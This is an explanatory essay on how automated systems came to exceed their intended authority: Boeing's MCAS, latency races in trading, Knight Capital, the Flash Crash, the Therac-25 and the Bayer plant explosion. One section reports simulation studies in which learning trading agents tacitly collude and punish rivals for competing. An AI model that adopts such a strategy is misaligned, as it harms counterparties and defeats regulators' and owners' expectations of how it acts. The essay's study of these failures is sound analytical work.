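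In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim the aircraft in a slow manoeuvre. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a meeting that week decided that MCAS did not need redesigning to deal with false sensor readings, because its effect was small compared with other systems'. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. That is true only if the crew fully reverses each trim change before MCAS activates again.

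### Four seconds or ten

Boeing assumed that pilots would see a mistaken activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency in which the trim motor keeps running, and would stop it within about four seconds. The same assumption appeared in FAA guidance on runaway stabilizers in general. When Boeing tested the failure in a simulator in 2012, one pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because by then the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

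The engineer who reported these tests asked colleagues whether they should rely on training and rate the failure as "hazardous", or assume that some pilots would be too slow and rate it as "catastrophic". Boeing chose the lower rating, which depended on pilots reacting in time but did not require a second sensor. The higher rating would have made a single sensor very hard to defend because, under FAA guidance, no single component failure should cause a catastrophe.

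The redesign made that reaction time more important. Under the original limit, one mistaken activation would have left the stabilizer 0.6 degrees out of place, however slowly the pilot reacted. Under the new limit, the stabilizer would be about 1.1 degrees out of place after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after nine. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

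A simulator test with so few pilots cannot establish how common slow reactions are. The NTSB later had evidence from three real flights, the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of them. A false angle-of-attack reading can also make the control column shake and the displays show wrong speeds and altitudes, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all these warnings at once.

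### Who knew about the redesign

Boeing's leaders approved the redesign at about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 the same morning, its chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. The two executives who had approved it said that someone should have told him, but they were not certain that anyone had.

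Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, later defended leaving MCAS out of the manual, saying the manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and omit details that are not useful to them. The vast majority of MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing was later criminally prosecuted over what it had told the FAA about MCAS.

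Courthouse News reports that, according to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the change, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. This is compatible with Boeing's account that it told the FAA about the wider operating range on numerous occasions and that FAA staff saw it in test flights. But the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still did not describe the low-speed function, so an engineer working from them would have had no reason to ask about it. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, several FAA engineers said they had never had a full picture of the system before then.

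Delegation made this gap harder to close. The FAA allows manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf, and The Columbian reports that the agency passed more of this work to Boeing as the MAX's approval progressed. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, or 87%. The FAA initially kept approval of the safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of another because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

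MCAS therefore had no single intended level of autonomy. Boeing's programme leaders had approved the stronger version without knowing important facts about it. The FAA's flight-test staff had seen it in operation. The engineers and training officials whose approval mattered most expected a weaker function that would hardly ever activate. From the day the MAX entered service, MCAS exceeded what they had agreed to, although the software was working as Boeing had designed it. In the crashes, it also violated Boeing's written requirement that it "not interfere with dive recovery".

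### Boeing's defence and the other causes

Boeing has maintained that the MAX met certification standards and that its pilots had a procedure for the failure. There is considerable support for the first claim. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* reports that the House committee's senior Republicans said the FAA had followed its existing process, but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluating. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that a later Inspector General audit also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that limitations in those processes and in FAA guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The committee's Democratic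 staff concluded that the rules were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months. Congress changed the certification law in 2020.

The best evidence for Boeing's claim about the procedure is the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident. The crew faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could do the same.

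That conclusion relied heavily on one success. The earlier crew showed that recovery was possible, but a design that depends on recovery is safe only if nearly every crew can recover. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, so it did not look much like a motor that would not stop. Boeing has since rewritten the checklist to cover stabilizer movement that is wrong for the flight conditions, as well as continuous movement. It also added a note that flying more slowly makes it easier to trim by hand, which pilots must do after switching off the motor.

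The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in the report, with Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. A repairer had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement angle-of-attack sensor, and the investigators could not establish whether anyone had tested it properly after installing it. A cockpit alert should have told MAX pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display.

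The Ethiopian investigators put more of the blame on MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces their finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy also complained that Ethiopia had published the final report without letting the NTSB review it, which she called "unprecedented". The NTSB's published comments therefore referred to an earlier draft.

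Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly and correctly to a mistaken activation, yet it tried to keep their training for the MAX to a minimum and left the function out of their manual. The NTSB may well be right that the crew's training deserved more attention, but that would do little to excuse the design.

### How the redesign cut back MCAS

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. MCAS stayed, because without it or something comparable the control column would still have felt too light to meet the rules. Boeing instead restricted what it could do:

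| | MCAS at the time of the crashes | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One per flight | Two, which the software compares |
| Response if the sensors disagree | None | MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if the readings stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| Movement per activation | Up to 2.5 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Possible each time the pilot used the trim switch | Only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
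| Total movement | No limit that preserved the pilots' control | MCAS shuts off while pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |

MCAS can still move the stabilizer as far in one activation as it could before the crashes, but pilots can now control the aircraft after a mistaken activation without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect MCAS to reach the limit on total movement, because the other changes should prevent repeated mistaken activations, but it wanted the limit as extra protection.

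The new version of MCAS can still rely on one sensor, because it keeps working if the computers detect a broken circuit in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one occurred, MCAS would move the stabilizer once, by at most 2.5 degrees.

After a wider review found another rare fault that pilots would have had to catch in time, Boeing also made the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other's commands to the stabilizer. The MAX's safety had previously depended on a pilot reacting within four seconds. The FAA now required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, however long the crew took to carry out the emergency procedure.

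## Speed and competition in automated trading

Boeing relied on pilots to catch a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. A stock-trading program can send thousands of orders in that time, and nobody approves them one by one. Trading firms intended most of this independence, but competition may push each firm to give its programs more freedom than it would if its rivals held back.

### From trading floors to programs

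In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged most trades. Brokers decided where to send their customers' orders. Market makers, who stand ready to both buy and sell, set prices and earned the spread between their buying and selling prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s. Their programs post and cancel prices in fractions of a second. The early evidence was mostly favourable, with narrower spreads and more informative prices.

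Brokers also handed over order routing to programs called routers, which split up each order and choose where to send the pieces. They did so partly because nobody could check every trading venue before prices changed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade the same US stocks. US rules increased the need for routers by generally barring a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), which regulates US stock markets, has proposed removing that requirement.

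People still choose the strategy, the limits and the customer's order. Programs decide nearly everything after that.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when a jump in the wider market makes it worth £10.02. The market maker's program tries to cancel the offer, and other firms' programs try to buy the share first. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a tiny lead is enough to win. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The winner profits only by being faster, not by knowing anything the losers don't.

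Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they cannot show who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all of the messages, about 2.2 billion, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed UK companies over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same stock and price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

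| Measure | Main estimate |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each of the 100 largest stocks | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Share of trading volume in those 100 stocks | About 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races that the top six firms won | 82% |
| Total at stake each year in the UK | About £60 million |
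| Total at stake each year in stock markets worldwide | About $5 billion |

A person needs about a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to react to something on a screen. A firm that waited for someone to approve each order would lose almost every race. Even an automated safety check that took 10 microseconds could turn a typical win into a loss.

The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and it depends on what counts as "almost the same moment". With windows between 50 microseconds and 3 milliseconds, the estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The cost to any one investor is small, around 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about it when they save for retirement.

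### Why a cautious firm can lose

The competitive-pressure argument runs as follows:

1. A firm gains an advantage by letting its programs act with fewer checks, because checks take time.
2. A firm that keeps its checks while its rivals drop theirs loses business to them.
3. No firm can count on its rivals to hold back.

Each firm therefore delegates more than it would if it knew that the others would be cautious.

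For example, imagine two firms that compete for £10 million a year in race profits. Each has a safety check that delays its orders by 10 microseconds. If one firm drops the check, it wins every race, but it also has accidents that cost it an average of £3 million a year. Otherwise the firms split the profits equally. One firm's annual earnings then depend on both firms' choices:

| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
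|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | £5 million | £0 |
| Firm drops the check | £7 million | £2 million |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns £2 million more by dropping the check. If both firms therefore drop it, each earns £2 million instead of the £5 million it would have earned had both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also how Aldridge describes the race for speed.

In this example, both firms drop the check even though each pays for all its own accidents. They would both keep it if accidents cost more than £5 million a year. Below that figure, competition leads them to take risks that bring them no combined gain. The limit is looser in practice, because some of the damage falls on other traders and a firm cannot lose more than it owns.

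The first two premises are plausible for speed, given how little time separates winners from losers. The evidence that firms sacrifice safety to gain speed is much weaker. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, specialised hardware and property next to exchanges among the things firms buy to be faster, and none of these requires a firm to loosen control over its programs. They measured the reward for being fast, but not how many checks firms have removed to get it.

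Competition does not push trading firms to weaken a check that every order has to pass. The London exchange's own computers run risk checks on incoming messages, and these checks slow all traders alike. Regulators can get a similar effect by requiring every broker to have controls, as the US market access rule does.

### Taking away the reward for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would treat all the orders in an interval as simultaneous and fill them at a single price. A delay of 10 microseconds would then matter only when it pushed an order past the end of an interval. If news arrives at random times, that would happen about once in 10,000 times, because a tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds. In the example above, dropping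 the check would bring in around £500 a year instead of £5 million, and neither firm would risk a £3 million accident for £500.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost investors pay to trade by 17%. But auctions delay price changes, because no one can trade between them. Aldridge reviews evidence from Taiwan, which cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 over 2010–2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more efficient. But the benefits went mainly to the faster traders, while private individuals who traded smaller companies' shares made bigger losses.

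Taiwan's experience is only modest evidence against the original proposal, because its auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the interval Budish and colleagues suggested. European auctions have a different weakness. The EU's securities regulator found that 99.9% of their orders took their prices from other markets, so the auctions contributed little to working out what a share was worth.

Batch auctions would not bring back human approval either. A tenth of a second between auctions is plenty of time for an automated check but too short for a person to read an order. An interval long enough for people to approve each trade would leave prices badly out of date.

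### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, received a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, SMARS kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

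The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

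In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange planned a new programme for small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for it and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. Knight reused the flag (a yes/no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg to activate the new code. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

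At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second.

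Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and fell behind under the volume of trades. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers as well.

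By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Pfeifer, 2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm and that a rival acquired it.

### A bug or too much autonomy?

This can reasonably be called a plain bug. Knight had always meant SMARS to send orders without human approval. The program did not acquire a new goal or permission, and Power Peg did not choose to buy shares.

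Each customer was supposed to set the total number of shares, and SMARS was supposed to decide only how to reach it. Once Power Peg was running without its counter, no person's decision limited how much SMARS traded. The $2 million limit is written evidence of how large a position Knight was willing to hold in that account. At that morning's average rate, the firm's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million within the first second.

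The bug started the unwanted trading, which lasted 45 minutes because safeguards were missing. If the account limit had been able to block orders, the same bug might have cost Knight very little. In practice, SMARS could commit billions of dollars of the firm's money, although Knight had never decided to allow this.

The term "drift" describes this history only loosely, because Knight made a few changes years apart rather than moving steadily toward danger. Each change was safe only under a certain condition. Leaving the counter out of Power Peg was harmless as long as nobody switched that code on, and Knight could safely reuse the flag only if it had deleted the old code everywhere. Rasmussen saw the same pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

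Competition may have contributed to Knight's failure. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, which left Knight less than a month to prepare for the launch. But most of the safeguards Knight lacked would not have slowed it down. A second technician could have checked the servers before trading began, and someone could have read the emails. The SEC faulted Knight's controls and procedures but did not find that the firm gave up safety for speed.

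The Knight case is better evidence on whether firms' own losses keep them careful. Knight's loss was about 38 times its $12 million penalty, yet the prospect of such a loss had not led it to install basic controls. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and firms can respond only to risks they notice. Other traders also bore part of the cost. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, although others got better ones.

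### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two years before a program malfunctioned at Knight, programs that were mostly following their instructions helped cause a much larger disruption. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value.

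The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated together. Their findings, included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, focus on a program that a fund manager used to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

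This rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and at that pace it finishes in 83 minutes. But fast traders may buy contracts only to resell them moments later. If they pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600 a minute and finishes in 21 minutes, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

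On 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders bought some of the futures contracts that an automated program was selling, then began selling them. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Five seconds is little time for people to think, but a very long time for programs that react in thousandths of a second. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped the recovery, though one episode cannot prove that it was the cause.

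Individual stocks were still in trouble. Many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply, a sensible precaution for each firm. But when many buyers withdrew at once, the remaining sellers had almost nobody to trade with, and some shares sold for a penny. Unlike these separate withdrawals, a pause across the whole exchange stops sellers as well as buyers.

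Several parties disputed how much blame the selling program deserved. On 1 October 2010, CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, responded to the findings by pointing out that much of the selling took place while the market was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that regulators were examining a firm that sold from 2:32 to 2:51 p.m., a period that includes the start of the recovery. The program's selling alone therefore cannot explain why prices moved as they did. CFTC commissioner Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", noting that bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous and that buyers were scarce before the large sale.

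A study that Aldridge reviews found that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

All of these accounts are consistent with each program acting only as independently as its designers intended. The fund manager's program had no price limit because someone had set it up without one. But the size of the crash depended on how the programs reacted to one another, and no firm had designed or approved that combination.

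### Learning traders that stop competing

A program that learns by trial and error can develop a strategy that nobody gave it, even if its authority stays the same. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, several simulated traders, each given an asset's true value, used a simple learning algorithm to decide how much to trade. Although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, they learned to trade cautiously, which earned them larger profits than they would have made by competing.

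Dou and colleagues found two ways that trading programs could all come to trade cautiously. When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned to respond to a large price movement by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits. The threat of this response kept each program cautious. When there was a lot of random trading, aggressive strategies sometimes did badly by chance. The programs then abandoned those strategies and seldom tried them again, so they all settled on cautious ones. Dou and colleagues call this second route "artificial stupidity".

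Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested for punishment more directly. Two learning programs each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and every sale lowered the price for both. In their model, with a starting price of $10, each program loses $13.00 to the falling price if both sell 10 units per period. If one program moves its last 10 units to the first period, it loses $12.40 and the other loses $13.90. If both do so, each loses $13.60.

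This is another prisoner's dilemma, but in all ten training runs both programs had lower costs than the competitive benchmark, though not as low as if they had sold evenly. Koulouris and Campajola then forced one program to open with a sale from a schedule that would have been profitable if its rival had not reacted. The rival sold faster over the next four periods, which pushed down the price while the first program still had units to sell. In every run, this cost the first program more than it had gained.

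Each program could see past prices but could not directly see the other's trades or holdings. An earlier companion study, *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), found that access to past prices made better-than-competitive results more frequent and more persistent.

Both programs in the punishment experiment sold exactly the amount they had to sell, so a limit like the one Knight failed to enforce would not have stopped them. They had instead taken over the decision of whether to compete. Their owners might welcome this because it saves them money, but the people on the other side of the trades pay more. A regulator that allowed the programs to trade on the assumption that they would compete would find that they did not.

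In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement or intent. His objection is strongest against the "artificial stupidity" result, in which the programs had learned badly. It is weaker where one program reliably punishes another for competing, although the law may still require an agreement.

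All this evidence comes from simulations. Dou and colleagues present their work as a qualitative proof of concept, and they gave all their traders the same algorithm. Koulouris and Campajola removed almost all random price movement, which makes a rival's behaviour much easier to detect than in a real market. Dou and colleagues' first result suggests that punishment may fail when prices are noisier. But learning programs are already entering real markets, and the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses the technique.

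Collusion also depends on how a program learns. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) argues that programs cannot collude if they learn to avoid any choice that another choice beats no matter what their rivals do. But it proves that some programs of another well-known type can reach arbitrarily high prices in a simple pricing game with two sellers. A firm could therefore choose a learning method that rules out collusion, but would have little commercial reason to if collusion made its trading more profitable.

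## Removing the safeguards around radiotherapy machines and chemical plants

Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on an account but had not connected the limit to the trading program that exceeded it. Hazardous machinery usually enforces its limits automatically, for example with a device that cuts off the heat when a tank gets too hot. But sometimes designers leave these devices out or operators disable them.

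### Controllers and interlocks

A controller runs a process from moment to moment. In a heated tank, for example, it reads the temperature and adjusts a steam valve to hold the liquid at 80°C. An interlock does nothing most of the time, but it might shut off the steam if the liquid reaches 95°C. Removing the interlock lets a faulty controller heat the tank beyond about 95°C, as far as the steam allows. The controller gains authority without any change to its program, and nobody would notice on an ordinary day because a working controller keeps the liquid well below 95°C.

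An interlock is not much use unless it is independent of the controller. If they share a thermometer that sticks at 70°C, the controller keeps heating and the interlock never acts. A check inside the controller's program has a similar weakness, since one programming error may both cause a dangerous command and disable the check.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold from late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Three of them died from complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from regulators' files, lawsuits and letters.

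The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the usual current at a metal target, and a filter evened out the X-ray beam. A turntable held the target, the filter and the magnets that spread the weaker beam in electron treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, a dangerously concentrated beam reached the patient.

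AECL and a French company had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that could already run without one. Both kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks, relying on software checks instead. One programmer developed the software over several years from Therac-6 code, and it also included some Therac-20 routines.

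In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register changes to the treatment mode. The turntable went to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The prescription was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.

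The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and, because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. In April the same fault gave a second patient at the centre an overdose that killed him three weeks later. The centre had treated more than 500 people with the machine before the first accident. The centre's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault, but only by editing the prescription very fast.

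The Therac-20's software contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 had been tripping since the machine arrived, sometimes three times a week when new students began using it and then not for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. Nobody had been in danger, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on.

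Accident investigators rarely get such a direct comparison, but it covers only the Tyler fault. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses, and the sixth, at Yakima in Washington state, had a different cause. There the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was zero. Each pass through that part of the program added one to the counter, which could not exceed 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient. The skipped check was one of those that AECL had used in place of hardware.

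The Therac-20's interlocks had also hidden the fault. Its safe treatments had depended on the software and hardware together, so they were little evidence of how the software would behave without the hardware. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, and that reusing well-tried code does not ensure that a new machine is safe.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Eleven machines were installed, none before late 1982, so the six overdoses by January 1987 amount to at least one for every eight years of a machine's service.

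AECL initially told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have caused such injuries. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch's design and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer, but AECL did not install one at the time. In February 1987 it agreed to do so, and to add a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after one excessive pulse. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe.

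AECL had given the software this role on purpose, but its safety analysis had excluded the errors that the role made dangerous, and one operator had been told in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up on reports. The software errors had other causes, but without the interlocks a single error could kill someone. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

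### How much protection an interlock adds

Chemical engineers estimate the value of a safeguard with a calculation called layers-of-protection analysis. They multiply the frequency of a fault by the chance that each protection fails to stop it. Suppose a controller develops a dangerous fault once in 10 years, an interlock fails once in 100 times it is needed, and an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in 10. A fault would then get past both protections about once in 10,000 years, or once in 100 years if the interlock were removed.

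| State of the protections | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock and alarm both available | 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 10,000 years |
| Interlock bypassed | 1/10 × 1/10 | 100 years |
| Interlock available, but the fault also silences the alarm | 1/10 × 1/100 | 1,000 years |
| Interlock bypassed, and the fault also silences the alarm | 1/10 | 10 years |

Bypassing the interlock makes an accident 100 times as likely, although the controller is just as reliable as before.

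*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) analyses a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield, England, in 2005, causing an enormous explosion. The standard Chambers uses does not let analysts assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In the example, the same gauge shows staff how full the tank is and triggers the high-level alarm, so a stuck gauge disables both the level reading and the alarm. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, an operator's response to an alarm should count as a protection only if the operator has enough time to respond, roughly 20 minutes.

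Chambers mainly argues that analysts should add up all the events that could start the same accident. If staff connect the wrong tank once in 200 fillings and do 50 fillings a year, this mistake happens about once in four years. Adding a controller fault once in 10 years gives a total of 0.35 events a year that the interlock and alarm in the table must stop. The expected time between accidents falls from 10,000 years to about 2,900, or to 29 if the interlock is bypassed.

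A brief bypass can also raise the accident rate more than its length suggests. Suppose staff bypass the interlock only during start-ups, which take up 1% of the year, but half of all controller faults occur then. The plant in the first row of the table would have an accident about once in 200 years, 50 times as often as with no bypass.

### The Bayer explosion

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded during a start-up at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two employees. This account follows the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

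The vessel, called the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the remaining liquid as fuel. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it, heat it to 135°C and only then let methomyl in, so that the insecticide would break down as it arrived. Methomyl releases heat as it decomposes, and in a cold vessel it could build up and later decompose all at once. One interlock kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, and another kept it shut until the liquid was circulating.

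Engineers originally specified a minimum temperature of 85°C, but raised it to 135°C after finding that methomyl did not break down well enough. They added a heater, but operators told the CSB that it reached only about 130°C. When the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short, some operators bypassed the temperature interlock, opened the valve by hand and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This worked because the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent.

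Bayer's hazard analysis team did not know about this workaround, and in 2005 it assumed that the interlocks were active during every phase of operation. It noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system but did not recommend restricting their access.

In 2008 Bayer replaced the vessel and installed a new control system. Operators did not have the password needed to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems during start-up. Bayer had formally trained the operators on the same kind of system for a neighbouring unit, but gave them little training for the methomyl unit, which was harder to run. The new system showed some quantities in unfamiliar units of measurement, and operators stuck paper conversion sheets to the console. The operators began the start-up before engineers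 had finished testing the controls.

A missing valve and a broken one upset the solvent mixture, so methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved. The liquid going to the residue treater contained as much as 40% methomyl, compared with the usual 22%. At about 4 a.m. an operator manually opened the feed valve to the treater, which was nearly empty and unheated. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed.

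The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed was on. About 1,300 gallons collected over the next 14 hours. When an operator started the circulation and the automatic heating cycle that evening, the steam supply to the heater was shut. Heat from the decomposing chemicals raised the temperature much as he expected, so he believed the heater was working.

A pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem, and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded eight minutes later. An alarm counts as a protection only if operators have at least 20 minutes to respond. Debris struck the shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

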